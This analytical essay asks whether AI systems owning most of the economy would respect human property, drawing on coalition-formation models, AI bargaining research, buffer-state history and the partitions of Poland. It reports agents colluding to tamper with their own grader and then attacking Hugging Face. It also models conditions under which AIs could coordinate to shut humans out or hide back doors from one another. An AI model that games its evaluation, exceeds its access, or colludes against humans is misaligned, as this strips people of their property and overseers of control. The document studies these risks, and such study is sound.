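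Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 games in which each of 16 agents could interact with only three neighbours. Networks with more centralised or clustered connections tended to get stuck with several competing conventions. If AI systems settled on rules for dividing resources in this way, people might face different rules depending on which systems were nearby.

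Critics have questioned whether the agents invent anything or just reproduce research from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the letter game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice was wise. In their *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli pointed out that the models they asked all answered as if there were a single partner. If agents had rigidly kept to the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. The source of the behaviour may not matter much for the division of resources, because a system trained on text about coordination games was probably also trained on text about the Treaty of Tordesillas.

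Aharon and colleagues used a task closer to dividing property than choosing letters is, a board game in which two players, without communicating, assign each of several disks to themselves or to the other. If their choices agree, the disk goes to the player they both named, and if not, both receive a penalty. Playing against recorded choices by university students, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a simple strategy of giving each disk to the nearer player. The study also tested more than 20 models on focal points without any conflict of interest. They often matched or beat humans, but did worse where the obvious answer depended on culture, and models from the same family coordinated better than mixed ones. Rival systems from different companies might therefore find it harder to settle on the same unspoken rule. None of the disks belonged to anyone beforehand, so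 the game could not show whether the models would have respected an owner who was not playing.

Unlike these experiments, one real incident involved an outsider. According to Passaro and colleagues, in July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the program grading them, which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents worked on the same benchmark for the same developer, so they were hardly rivals, but they had organised themselves around a shared aim at the expense of a company that had no say in it.

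## Whether AI systems that ignored human property could trust their own

An AI system that took human property might make its own property less safe, because other systems would learn that owners can lose what they hold. The *precedent argument* is that AI systems would therefore respect human property to protect their own. The term *q* in the condition for leaving a holding alone is the taker's loss of security. In the worst case for humans, they can do no damage, have nothing to sell and no AI system cares about them, so only *q* could protect their holdings.

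### From shared law to the fear of being next

Robin Hanson's comparison with choosing a country to retire in comes from *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote it after a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, but he thought law mattered more. He argued that someone forced to emigrate would be unlikely to choose a country by its answers to a values survey, and would care much more about work, prices and theft. He did not explain why powerful robots would keep applying their law to humans.

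*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post by a reader who at first found Hanson's claim unlikely, explains how it could be true. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants. Law is a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. A majority could abandon that commitment and rob a minority, but the plotters would have to recruit one another without anyone reporting them. If they succeeded, they would form a smaller group with a record of robbing minorities. The next robbery would be easier to organise, and many who had joined the first could expect to be victims of the second. Neither obstacle depends on human psychology. The blogger admits, though, that people also spare the weak out of compassion, so human societies don't clearly show how much law achieves by itself.

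Guive Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, gives the fullest version of the argument. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He describes secure property as a focal point that does not depend on owners liking each other. He argues that if AI systems robbed humans, each would have to consider whether it would be robbed next. They would also find less to buy, since few would work or invest under the threat of confiscation. Assadi thinks this would hold even if human labour were worthless and people lived entirely on rents and dividends. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's case for AI rights, by contrast, assumes that AI systems would want to hire people.

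The argument applies only to AI systems that own property, and none do today. A system without property has nothing that could become less secure, so its q is zero. Assadi therefore wants the law to give wages and property to future systems with lasting goals.

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Assadi why a company would pay to train a system that could keep its own wages. Assadi answered that companies could train systems to hand over their wages, or could own a stake in them. Filan pointed out that a company that can train a system to give up its wages can probably train it to respect people directly. Assadi expects the first systems to be easy to train in this way and later generations to drift, and he wants property law in place before they do.

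### How much fear would be enough

Suppose humans own 1 per cent of everything and AI systems own the rest. The systems could take the human share and divide it in proportion to what each already has, so a system with 99 units would end up with 100. If taking the human share also created a 1 per cent chance that the system would later lose everything, it could expect to keep 0.99 × 100 = 99 units, the same as it started with. If the risk were any higher, the system would be worse off on average.

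If humans owned half of everything, the same robbery would take a system from 50 units to 100, and only a 50 per cent chance of later losing everything would cancel the gain. The precedent argument is therefore weakest while humans still own a lot. Today humans are also protected because they run the power stations and do most of the work. They would be most at risk if they lost those advantages before AI systems had built up much property of their own.

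Assadi illustrates the argument with Alaska, whose non-federal property he values at roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could win a war against them. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main deterrent is that confiscation would destroy trust in property everywhere. Each American outside Alaska would gain only about $3,000, so even a slight loss of confidence that their own homes and savings were safe would outweigh the gain.

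Nobody has tried to rob Alaska, so the example cannot show which deterrent matters most. Filan noted that Alaskans would fight back, and that his own position was much like theirs. Humans living on dividends among far more capable machines could not rely on that similarity.

Assadi uses War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, as evidence from an actual confiscation. The new government nationalised industry without compensation, seized crops from peasants and banned private trade. Speaking from memory on AXRP, he said that as a result industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and urban wages by about two thirds, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people.

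The scholarly figures are about as grim. In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, Markevich and Harrison (2011) estimate that Russia's national income fell by more than three fifths between 1913 and 1921. It had already fallen by nearly a fifth by 1917, but output per head then halved in two years. The civil war makes the cause harder to identify. Markevich and Harrison still conclude that confiscation and rule by decree did more damage than the fighting, because output fell fastest before the fighting peaked in 1919, and fell most in the industries that the state took over. Peasants had no reason to grow a surplus that they expected to lose. Recovery began in 1922, after the government let private trade and small private industry return.

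Assadi is right that confiscation can wreck an economy. But the Bolsheviks took from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, and output collapsed partly because those people stopped producing. Humans who lived on dividends would have no output to withhold. Taking their property would do similar damage only if it led the AI systems that did the work to expect the same treatment and produce less.

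### Useful owners and useless ones

Filan's main objection is that taking human property need not make AI systems fear for their own. Property rights are valuable because they get productive agents to work and invest, and taking from people who produce nothing would not weaken that incentive. AI systems could agree that only those who do useful work keep their property, which would protect even a fairly weak system as long as it worked.

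Assadi replied that the job would not last. He imagined three grades of AI system, A, B and C, with A the weakest. One day newer systems will leave A with savings but nothing useful to do. A will then be in the same position as the humans, and a rule that allows robbing the useless will apply to it too.

Filan suggested that engineers might keep upgrading A, since they can design AI systems to be easy to upgrade, whereas nobody designed the human brain that way. Assadi asked why people couldn't have upgrades too. Filan also wondered what would happen once AI designs could no longer improve. Assadi guessed that changing fashions would still make some systems obsolete, but called this reasoning very speculative.

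Even if A expects to become useless, sparing humans helps A only if it affects how C later treats A. A gains nothing by restraint if C would rob it anyway, and A can rob humans safely if C would spare it anyway, perhaps because C has a separate reason to respect AI property. The precedent argument works only if C respects old claims because everyone before it did.

Assadi has another answer, which applies even to systems that will never become obsolete. Such systems might depend on weaker ones that do face obsolescence, and the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans robbed. Filan imagined a world where the best systems did 60 per cent of the work and weaker ones did 40 per cent. The best could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option no human conqueror has had. Assadi thought the weaker systems might destroy the computers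 first. He also expected that small, cheap models would always suit some repetitive jobs, so the winners would just have to build replacements for the ones they had killed.

Filan then raised the treatment of animals. People can already foresee AI systems more powerful than themselves. If they strongly feared being treated the same way, they might stop killing pigs to set a better example, but most people who work on AI risk don't seem to be vegetarians. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about it, while AI systems would certainly know that successors were coming. He added that animals kill each other and sometimes kill people, so sparing them wouldn't return a favour, though he said he might have to go back to being a vegetarian. His objections are fair, and human property is an existing rule that AI systems could keep, while there is no general rule against killing animals.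 But this is one of the few cases where anyone expects stronger successors, and the expectation has changed behaviour very little.

Having more AI systems strengthens the precedent argument, because a lone system has no other to fear. But it also raises the chance that one of them will rob humans. Filan supposed that each system might have a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so. If a hundred such systems acted independently, the chance that at least one would do it is about 39 per cent, and the others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning. He hoped that AI systems would police one another, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

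### What a theft reveals about the thief

Yudkowsky and Soares compare robbing humans to taking a hen's eggs, which gives nobody a reputation as a thief. They assume everyone already agrees that hens own nothing. But human owners would appear in the same land registers and shareholder lists as AI owners, so taking from them would break a rule that the AI systems also used.

Robbing a human makes an AI system look more dangerous to other AI systems only if it gives them new information. Suppose that out of 100 systems, 10 would rob any owner too weak to resist, 40 would rob only humans, and 50 would rob nobody. A weak AI system that knew this would put the chance that any one of them was a threat to it at 10 per cent. If it then saw that system rob a human, the chance would rise to 20 per cent, because 10 of the 50 systems that would rob humans would also rob a weak AI system. If instead 10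 would rob any weak owner and the other 90 would rob only humans, the chance would stay at 10 per cent, because every system would rob humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect practically every AI system to prefer a world without human property, so they have good reason to expect that taking it would not damage a system's reputation. Assadi's argument depends on many systems refusing to rob humans. Some could refuse out of concern for people or because of their training. A few such systems would help humans both by leaving their property alone and by making theft look worse in the others.

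### Three other rules the systems might adopt

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AI systems could cheaply switch to a different focal point, and he considers three.

Under one of them, a single superintelligence owns everything. It would not need anyone's trust, so it would have no q. Assadi thinks this could happen if AI systems improved their own software so fast that one left the rest of the world behind. He draws on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth with a parameter *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If AI systems do the research, better software means more research. Each doubling then comes sooner than the last if *r* is above 1, and later if *r* is below 1.

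Assadi gives about even odds that r has been above 1 in recent AI research. But that progress also relied on more chips and more data. In a sudden explosion, the supply of chips would be fixed and the systems would have to produce all their own data. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5 to 10 per cent. He also expects a long period of cooperation with humans because AI abilities are uneven. When he was writing, the best models could solve olympiad mathematics but struggled to book a flight. Gaps like that can close quickly, so they are weak evidence about how long cooperation would last.

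His estimate also leaves out slower routes to dominance, and he told Filan that a single system pulling ahead slowly would be worse than several advancing gradually. If AI systems get property rights, he puts the overall risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 per cent, and a major part of that risk is a sudden leap by one system or a tightly coordinated group. Without those rights, he thinks the risk might be twice as high. He presented these figures as guesses.

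The next possibility is a rule that protects only those with superhuman ability to coordinate. Assadi doubts that AI systems would coordinate well enough to act as one. Even perfectly rational parties have secrets and cannot always bind themselves to keep promises. Sharing code would help less than people imagine, he argues, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Two systems could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce their agreement, but one might hide a back door in it.

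Yudkowsky and Soares are more optimistic about AI systems' ability to coordinate, and so more pessimistic about humans' prospects. They think AI systems could inspect each other's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves to make inspection easier. Humans couldn't join in, because they couldn't tell an honest design from a deceptive one. A system that could read its rivals' intentions would not have to infer them from how those rivals treated humans, and q would shrink. But it could not inspect successors not yet built, which are the ones Assadi's A systems have to worry about. To be safe from them, it would need an enforcer it trusted to last.

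Filan asked why AI systems wouldn't exclude humans as humans exclude animals. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if people had already found every great advance in coordination. Assadi replied that people don't trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer. An ice-cream seller on a beach probably doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure, but Amazon does not seize his stall. Assadi concluded that anyone who can understand basic property rights gets them, provided that both sides began under the same system. But the seller relies on courts and police that are stronger than he is and that Amazon does not run. If AI systems ran the courts, he would keep that protection only if they chose to provide it.

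More advances in coordination would not necessarily weaken Assadi's argument. If AI systems expected several, those that had made one advance might fear missing the next. Humans would be in more danger if there were only one great advance to make and every AI system that mattered had made it.

Assadi's last alternative is a system in which only AI systems own property. He points out that most possible divisions between groups never lead to war, and that wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideologies or from attempts to keep a threat credible. Coalitions that mix humans and AI systems seem just as natural to him as coalitions of AI systems alone. He thinks denying AI systems rights would make the division between them and humans more prominent, and cites the 1804 massacre of the French in Haiti, which followed a slave revolt.

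This is the weakest part of his case. AI systems could record only one another's claims without going to war with humans or feeling hostile towards them. The two groups are already easy to tell apart, since humans can legally own things and AI systems cannot. Such a clear difference also makes robbing one group less frightening to the other. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that robbing a group so obviously different may look like a special case with a natural stopping point.

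### The record of taking from outsiders

The expulsion of Native Americans from their land is the most obvious historical evidence against Assadi, and he argues that it was a costly mistake. By his account, President Thomas Jefferson wanted the Cherokee and other nations to take up intensive farming. They would then need perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States could acquire the rest through what he calls a semi-coerced sale. He says the plan was working when President Andrew Jackson abandoned it and sent the Cherokee and others to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi blames this change on racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out. He argues that nations further west then stopped trusting American offers, and the wars against them became more costly.

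If he is right about those wars, the removal set a precedent that other Native nations learned from, but white landowners in Georgia had no reason to think they were next. Their state gave Cherokee land to white citizens in an 1832 lottery, and the winners held it under ordinary Georgia titles. Jefferson's plan is not very comforting either. Assadi considers it economically rational, though not necessarily just, and it would have left the Cherokee with a small part of what they had.

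Assadi's closest example of a total expropriation that benefited the people who carried it out is Tasmania. Its people had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had lost much of their technology. British settlers killed many of them in the early nineteenth century and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where most died. Assadi argues that the settlers had no Tasmanian authorities to negotiate with, and that the two peoples had never shared a system of property. The claim about negotiation is doubtful, because in 1846 Aboriginal Tasmanians exiled to Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, recalling an agreement with the colony's former governor that they said they had kept. In any case, the expropriation did not make the settlers' own farms less secure.

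Assadi is right that conquerors seldom take everything. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India. But on AXRP he explained the Spanish case by saying that local nobles made a conquered country easier to run. He also told the story of Yelü Chucai, an adviser who persuaded the Mongols to tax the Chinese instead of killing them and turning China into pasture. In both cases, the conquered people were useful to their conquerors, whereas Assadi's argument is supposed to protect humans who are useful to nobody.

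Europeans took land from non-Europeans for centuries without making their own property worthless, and in some countries it became more secure over the same period. Douglass North and Barry Weingast studied how this happened in seventeenth-century England. As PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* summarises their work, what mattered was how firmly the rules bound the ruler. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, in which the ruler respects limits when it is in the ruler's own interest. On this account, an English landowner had to watch how the king treated other English landowners, and could learn little about that from the seizure of land in Virginia. European states were less safe from each other, as the partitions of Poland showed.

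This counts strongly against a general precedent effect, in which any confiscation frightens every owner, but there could still be a local effect, in which it frightens the owners most likely to be next. Assadi adapts the lines by Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation. He had not expected the regime to include them among its targets. Owners close to the boundary between protected and unprotected property have reason to fear that it will move, and among AI systems those would be the oldest and least useful. Whether their fear protected humans would depend on how much the stronger systems needed these weaker ones.

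### A sharp or a blurred boundary

If the precedent effect depends on the boundary between humans and AI systems, people could try to keep that boundary blurred. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends a wide range of robots and robot-human mixtures, along with trade and friendship between robots and humans, and warns against separate laws for each side. But AI systems would probably have little trouble telling who was human, so mixed ownership might work better than mixed appearance. Suppose a human pension fund and an AI system each own half of a power company, and the company owes money to a second AI system. If a third system seized the pension fund's shares, the co-owner and the lender would both have to worry about who controlled the company. The protection would be weaker if the third system could transfer the shares cleanly and promise to honour every AI claim.

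Gradual change helps create such ties. Assadi thinks expropriation is most likely if a powerful and clearly separate society of AI systems suddenly meets human society, and least likely if varied systems join mixed organisations over time. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, expects thousands of firms to become hybrids of human and AI workers. In an essay in his series *Classical Liberal AGI*, he argues that AI systems would grow faster by leasing factories and buying power from people than by building their own civilisation in the desert.

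But humans could also lose their wealth little by little during a gradual transition. Patel compares future humans to American pensioners, who live partly on taxes that workers pay because refusing would be more trouble. A reader replied that groups that lose economic power rarely keep political power. AI systems with political influence could raise taxes on human wealth a little each year, or force people to sell land at a low price. Owners are used to taxes and compulsory purchase, so these would cause much less alarm than open robbery. The precedent argument therefore gives little reason to expect AI systems to avoid such measures.

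Shared courts would help protect human property only if they applied the same rule to everyone. When the US Supreme Court ruled in 1823 against people who had bought land from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations, American landowners did not think their own deeds were in danger, because the ruling confirmed them. A court shared by humans and AI systems could likewise confirm AI titles while rejecting human ones, unless both rested on the same rule, so that a judge could not weaken one without weakening the other.

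## When strong parties can shut out a weaker one

An AI system might need help from other AI systems to take human property, and a weaker helper might refuse for fear of being robbed next. Whether this fear protects humans depends on how much power each party has and whether AI systems can make binding promises.

### Why three can be safer than two

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, modelled a struggle for power in a society where nobody can enforce a promise. Each party has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition has the combined power of its members. A coalition is *winning* if it holds more than half the power of everyone still in the game. It can then throw out the others, who get nothing and never return. The winners may then throw out some of their own members, until nobody left has both the power and the wish to throw out anyone else.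 Those who remain share the resources, on the simplest assumption in proportion to their power, so each of them wants to belong to the coalition with the least total power.

Nobody can promise an ally a bigger share, or promise not to throw that ally out later. A coalition therefore lasts only if it is *self-enforcing*, meaning that no subgroup is both able and willing to throw out the rest. Two parties with unequal power never form such a coalition, because the stronger one holds more than half of their combined power and would throw out the weaker one.

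Three parties can all keep their places even when any two of them could throw out the third. Suppose their powers are 3, 4 and 5. The parties with 3 and 4 could throw out the one with 5, but then the one with 4 would throw out the one with 3. The one with 3 foresees this and refuses. In every other pair, the weaker party would also be thrown out next, so it refuses too. Nobody has a majority alone, so all three stay. This group doesn't follow the pattern that the economist Gordon Tullock thought was typical of juntas, which is to shrink to one man. *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) describes his view as popular.

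For larger groups, Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the least powerful coalition that is both winning and self-enforcing ends up ruling. The whole group is considered only if no smaller coalition qualifies. Members of the ruling coalition all get a larger share than they would in a more powerful one, and together they have the majority needed to bring it about. The rule gives a single answer as long as no two coalitions have exactly the same power.

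Weaker parties can combine to throw out the strongest, as the three weakest do when the powers are 3, 4, 5 and 10. Acemoglu and colleagues use similar numbers to interpret Stalin's Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union. It ordered the execution of 17 of the 40 members appointed to it between 1919 and 1952. They imagine five members with powers 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. Everyone is safe while all five are alive, because 20 is just under half the total of 42. If any of the other four dies, the strongest takes over alone. If the strongest dies, the three weakest throw out the member with 10, much as Stalin's colleagues overthrew the security chief Lavrentiy Beria four months after Stalin's death.

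Someone who chooses the numbers afterwards can make them fit many stories, and Acemoglu and colleagues say that Soviet politics was much more complicated. But they proved that under majority rule, a self-enforcing coalition stops being self-enforcing if it gains or loses any one member.

### Humans with a power of 1

Humans currently have far more power than any AI system. Suppose that this changes, and that humans have a power of 1 while each AI system has at least 5. The rule then gives these results:

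| Power of the AI systems | Needed for a majority | Who rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5.5 | more than 5.75 | humans and both AIs |
| 5 and 7 | more than 6.5 | the AI with 7 |
| 5, 7 and 9 | more than 11 | the three AIs |
| 5, 5.2 and 5.5 | more than 8.35 | humans and the AIs with 5 and 5.2 |

When the two AIs have strengths of 5 and 5.5, neither has a majority of the total strength, counting humans. Together they could throw humans out, but the stronger AI would then throw out the weaker one, so the weaker one refuses. When the AIs have strengths of 5 and 7, the second is stronger than the first and humans combined, so it takes everything.

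Suppose humans have a power of 1 and three AIs have 5, 7 and 9, so nobody has a majority alone. The three AIs can rule together because the strongest has less power than the other two combined (9 against 12). But a coalition of humans and any two of the AIs would be unstable, because the stronger AI would have more power than its two partners combined (7 against 6, 9 against 6, or 9 against 8). The AIs can therefore throw humans out without then turning on one another.

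When the three AIs have power of 5, 5.2 and 5.5, any three parties form a winning and self-enforcing coalition. The least powerful such coalition is humans and the two weaker AIs, whose combined power is 11.2, compared with 15.7 for the three AIs. The weaker AIs prefer humans as a partner because humans claim so little. The AI with power of 5 gets 45 per cent of the resources in this coalition, but would get only 32 per cent with the other two AIs.

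A weak party matters when the gap between two strong ones is smaller than its own power, because its support then decides which of them is stronger. One small gap may be enough. If three AIs had power of 5, 7 and 7.5, humans would rule with the two strongest. The weaker AI in such a pair also benefits from humans staying strong. If human power in the first case fell from 1 to 0.4, the AI with 5.5 would outweigh the other two parties combined and exclude both.

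Small gaps in power don't always help humans when there are more AIs. Suppose there are five AIs, with powers from 5 to 5.4 in steps of 0.1. Humans and any two AIs fall short of a majority, but the three weakest AIs have a majority and can rule together without humans. If a sixth AI with power 5.5 joins, no three parties have a majority. No coalition of four, five or six is self-enforcing either, so all seven parties stay, including humans. Acemoglu and colleagues found a similar pattern among parties of nearly equal power, where only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can rule.

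These examples give little reason for confidence that humans would be safe, because they assume that the slightest majority is enough to destroy an ally. That is unlikely if defending is easier than attacking. The model allows for this by raising the share of power a coalition needs to win above half. If a coalition needed 55 per cent, the AI with 5.5 could no longer throw out the one with 5, since it holds only 52 per cent of their combined power. The two AIs could then safely throw humans out. Humans would also lose their place in the last case in the table, leaving the AIs with 5 and 5.2 to rule alone.

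### Whether AI systems could bind themselves

A *commitment* binds a party to a promise it would later profit from breaking, so that others can rely on the promise. Suppose the AIs with 5 and 5.5 could commit never to attack each other. Excluding humans would then raise their shares of the resources from 43 and 48 per cent to 48 and 52 per cent, so they would exclude them. The commitment reverses the result because the weaker AI was keeping humans in only because the stronger one might otherwise attack it.

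But humans might gain if they could take part in such promises. Humans and the weaker AI have a combined power of 6, enough for a majority. If they could bind themselves to share in proportion to power, the weaker AI would get 83 per cent and humans 17 per cent, about twice what humans would get if all three parties stayed. The stronger AI would try to outbid this offer. Humans are in most danger if, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, AI systems can make binding promises to each other but not to humans.

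DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make commitments that humans cannot. In the model, two systems bargain over a resource. Each eventually commits to a *program*, a procedure that determines what the system will demand and what it will do if bargaining fails. What the program prescribes can depend on information about the other system's program. Before choosing a program, a system can make partial commitments, such as ruling out any offer below half, or delay while it thinks or develops better ways to prove what it has committed to.

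In the case with humans, the weaker AI might adopt a program like this: "If I can verify that your program will never turn on me, I will help you against the humans. Otherwise I will side with them." Such a *conditional commitment* would reward the stronger AI for making itself trustworthy. The weaker AI would also avoid the risk of helping first and hoping the stronger one kept its word.

Verifying an ally's commitments is the difficult part. DiGiovanni's examples include interpretability tools, which people use to work out what is happening inside a neural network and which could let one AI check another's commitments. But Assadi argues that the networks may be too opaque for this. A system might behave well in every test and still betray its ally in a situation the tests missed. It could also change after the inspection, through further training or by handing control to a successor. The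 weaker AI would need to know how its ally would behave long after humans had gone, when the ally had most to gain from betrayal.

Training a successor together might work better. The two AIs could agree on its aims, put it in charge of their machines and stop being rivals. DiGiovanni mentions the instructions for such a successor as something AI systems might bargain over. With a successor in charge, neither AI would have to rely on the other's good behaviour for long, but each would have to be sure that the successor had the agreed aims. Assadi worries that a jointly built "treaty bot" could contain a hidden back door, and so could a jointly trained successor. The handover would also be dangerous, because whichever AI gave up its machines first would be at the other's mercy. They could hand over their machines a little at a time, as long as no single step gave either one a decisive advantage.

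The weaker AI gets 5/11.5 of the resources if it keeps humans in. If it helps throw them out, it gets 5/10.5 when its ally keeps the promise and nothing when the ally breaks it. Helping is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the ally keeps the promise is greater than 10.5/11.5, or about 91 per cent, so a fairly small doubt about hidden flaws would be enough to protect humans. If humans held a larger share of the resources than of the power, the AI would gain more from throwing them out and would accept a greater risk.

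DiGiovanni sets such doubts aside by assuming that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. The model is therefore more useful for showing what AI systems could do with reliable commitments than for judging whether they will have any. It also allows that the systems might commit to incompatible demands, as human negotiators sometimes do.

The AIs could also shut out humans without relying on promises to each other. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a party may want to give away some of its power before the struggle begins. If the stronger AI gave the weaker one 0.25 units of power, each would have 5.25 and neither could shut out the other. They could then exclude humans and take half of the resources each, which is more than either would get with humans included. Exact equality would be hard to measure and harder to maintain, but rough equality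 is enough if it takes 55 per cent of the power to win. Two AI systems that could see and count each other's data centres might find it easier to keep their power roughly equal than to judge each other's intentions.

### States that lie between rivals

The historical evidence is less reassuring for weak parties than the case of two well-matched AIs. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to disappear than other states. She argues that each rival fears the other will conquer the buffer and gain a strategic advantage, and that here too, neither can make a binding promise to leave it alone.

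Fazal uses "state death" to mean that a state formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. The loss need not be permanent, and the population may survive it. Fazal's later essay *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) reports that between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared every three years on average, although there were only about a third as many states as now.

According to *State Death in the International System*, Knowt's study notes on the 2004 article, Fazal studied 202 states that had at least 500,000 people and some form of international recognition. Of these, 50 died, 35 of them violently. Fazal counted a state as a buffer if it lay between two long-standing rivals that were not separated by an ocean. She then estimated statistically how much a factor raises or lowers a state's risk of dying in a given year if it has survived until then. In Knowt's summary, being a buffer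 multiplied the risk of violent death by about 2.4 and the risk of any kind of death by about 3.1.

A risk 2.4 times as high can still be small in any one year. If an ordinary state had a 0.5 per cent chance of dying each year, a buffer state would have a 1.2 per cent chance. Over fifty years, their chances of dying would be about 22 and 45 per cent. Most buffer states would survive a generation, but their cumulative risk would become very high over a longer period.

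Fazal also accounted for each state's power and alliances. She found only a tenuous link between power and survival, so a buffer state could not rely on becoming somewhat stronger to keep itself safe. This fits poorly with the coalition model, in which a small increase in power can decide who stays.

Territorial disputes might explain the pattern instead, if they both create rivalries around a state and lead to its conquest. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicted state death. Douglas Lemke later tested both explanations in *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025). He found strong support for the claim that being a buffer endangers a state, and none for the explanation based on territorial disputes. He also found that buffer states were more likely to lose wars, which helps explain why more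 of them died. Lemke's data, which Gleditsch describes in a note on the book, go back to 1810 and include groups that control territory without outside recognition, so Fazal's finding is not just a result of counting only recognised states.

Fazal found that conquest and occupation of whole states almost ceased after 1945, and Knowt puts a state's risk of violent death at about 6 per cent of its earlier level. In her 2022 essay, Fazal attributes much of the change to a norm against taking territory by force, which the United States helped write into the UN Charter and then had the strength to enforce. Nuclear weapons also made war between great powers more dangerous, and trade gave countries access to each other's resources without conquest. These changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the norm achieved by itself.

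Nineteenth-century history suggests that such a norm can protect rivals from each other without protecting anyone else. *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves* (Goettlich, 2025) reports that European states took no territory from each other's formal colonies between 1815 and 1914. They nearly fought over Panjdeh in Central Asia in 1885 and Fashoda on the upper Nile in 1898, but held back. During the same century, they conquered non-European peoples with great violence.

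Recognition was important even for peoples Europeans did business with. Britain signed treaties with Indian states from Sindh to Punjab, and many Indian leaders thought these recognized their statehood. But the British never opened diplomatic missions there, and Fazal says the lack of missions was often a prelude to invasion. In the terms used for 1493, those states had a voice in some agreements with Britain but no secure standing. The agreement Yudkowsky and Soares imagine between two AIs would give humans no standing either.

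### The partitions of Poland

Fazal uses Poland as a case study, although it disappeared before her data begin. In the eighteenth century, the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth lay between Russia, Prussia and Austria. Russia already dominated the Commonwealth and was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire. The Russian victories alarmed Austria, and Frederick the Great of Prussia feared that Austria would go to war. He promoted a settlement in which all three powers would take land from Poland. In August 1772 Russia took 92,000 square kilometres, Austria 83,000 and Prussia 36,000. About 4.5 million people lived in these territories. The three powers then made the Polish parliament ratify the losses.

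The powers could settle their quarrel over Ottoman territory by each taking some Polish land, so that none fell behind the others, even though the Poles had not caused the quarrel. AI systems might similarly use human property to settle a dispute about something that humans neither own nor know about.

Poland then tried to rely on one of its rivals against another. In March 1790 it signed a defensive alliance with Prussia, which wanted an ally against Austria or Russia. The Poles believed the alliance would protect them while they reformed their government, and in May 1791 they adopted a new constitution. But Prussia felt threatened by a stronger Poland. When Russia invaded in May 1792, Prussia refused to help, arguing that the Poles had not consulted it about the constitution. The next year it joined Russia in a second partition, in which Russia took 250,000 square kilometres, Prussia took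 58,000 and Austria got nothing. After the Poles revolted in 1794, all three powers divided what was left, and there was no independent Polish state again until 1918.

Prussia's treatment of Poland shows why a weak party cannot always rely on being useful to one of two rivals. In the coalition model, the weaker AI wants humans to stay strong because their power protects it from the stronger AI. Prussia had a similar reason to support Poland against Russia, but it also had claims on Polish land and did not want Poland to be a strong neighbour. Nothing forced Prussia to keep the alliance once Russia offered it a share of Polish land.

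The partitions also show that mutual fear does not have to end in a race. The three powers distrusted each other but agreed on who would take what. None was stronger than the other two combined, as with the AIs at 5, 7 and 9, so they could divide Poland without much fear that one would immediately conquer the others. Other governments mostly resigned themselves to the result. Jurists later condemned the partitions as illegal, but their condemnation did not restore Poland.

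### Taking alone and taking together

Distrust protects a weak party when nobody can take its holdings without a partner. If two AIs have strengths of 5 and 5.5, neither can shut humans out alone, and the weaker AI won't help because it expects to be shut out next. Humans would be worse off if the AIs trusted each other more.

A buffer state is in the opposite position. Either rival can seize it without the other's help, and each fears that the other will do so first. This distrust gives both a reason to seize it quickly, even if both would prefer to leave it alone. The buffer would be safer if the rivals could trust each other's promises to stay out.

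Suppose each of two AI systems could seize a town's power station by itself. A system that seized it would gain 4 but lose 6 through damage, lost trade and less secure property, for a net loss of 2. If neither seizes it, nothing changes. But if only the rival does, the system loses 3 in trade with the town and another 4 because its rival is stronger. It therefore compares a certain loss of 2 with a possible loss of 7. Seizing the station is the better choice if the system thinks the chance that its rival will seize it if it holds back is more than 2 in 7, or about 29 per cent. The rival can reason in the same way, so the more one system fears a seizure, the more reason the other has to fear one too.

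Losing trade with the town no longer gives a system a reason to leave the station alone if it expects its rival to destroy that trade anyway. Even a system with some concern for the town might take the station, and justify this on the grounds that it would at least treat the town better than its rival would.

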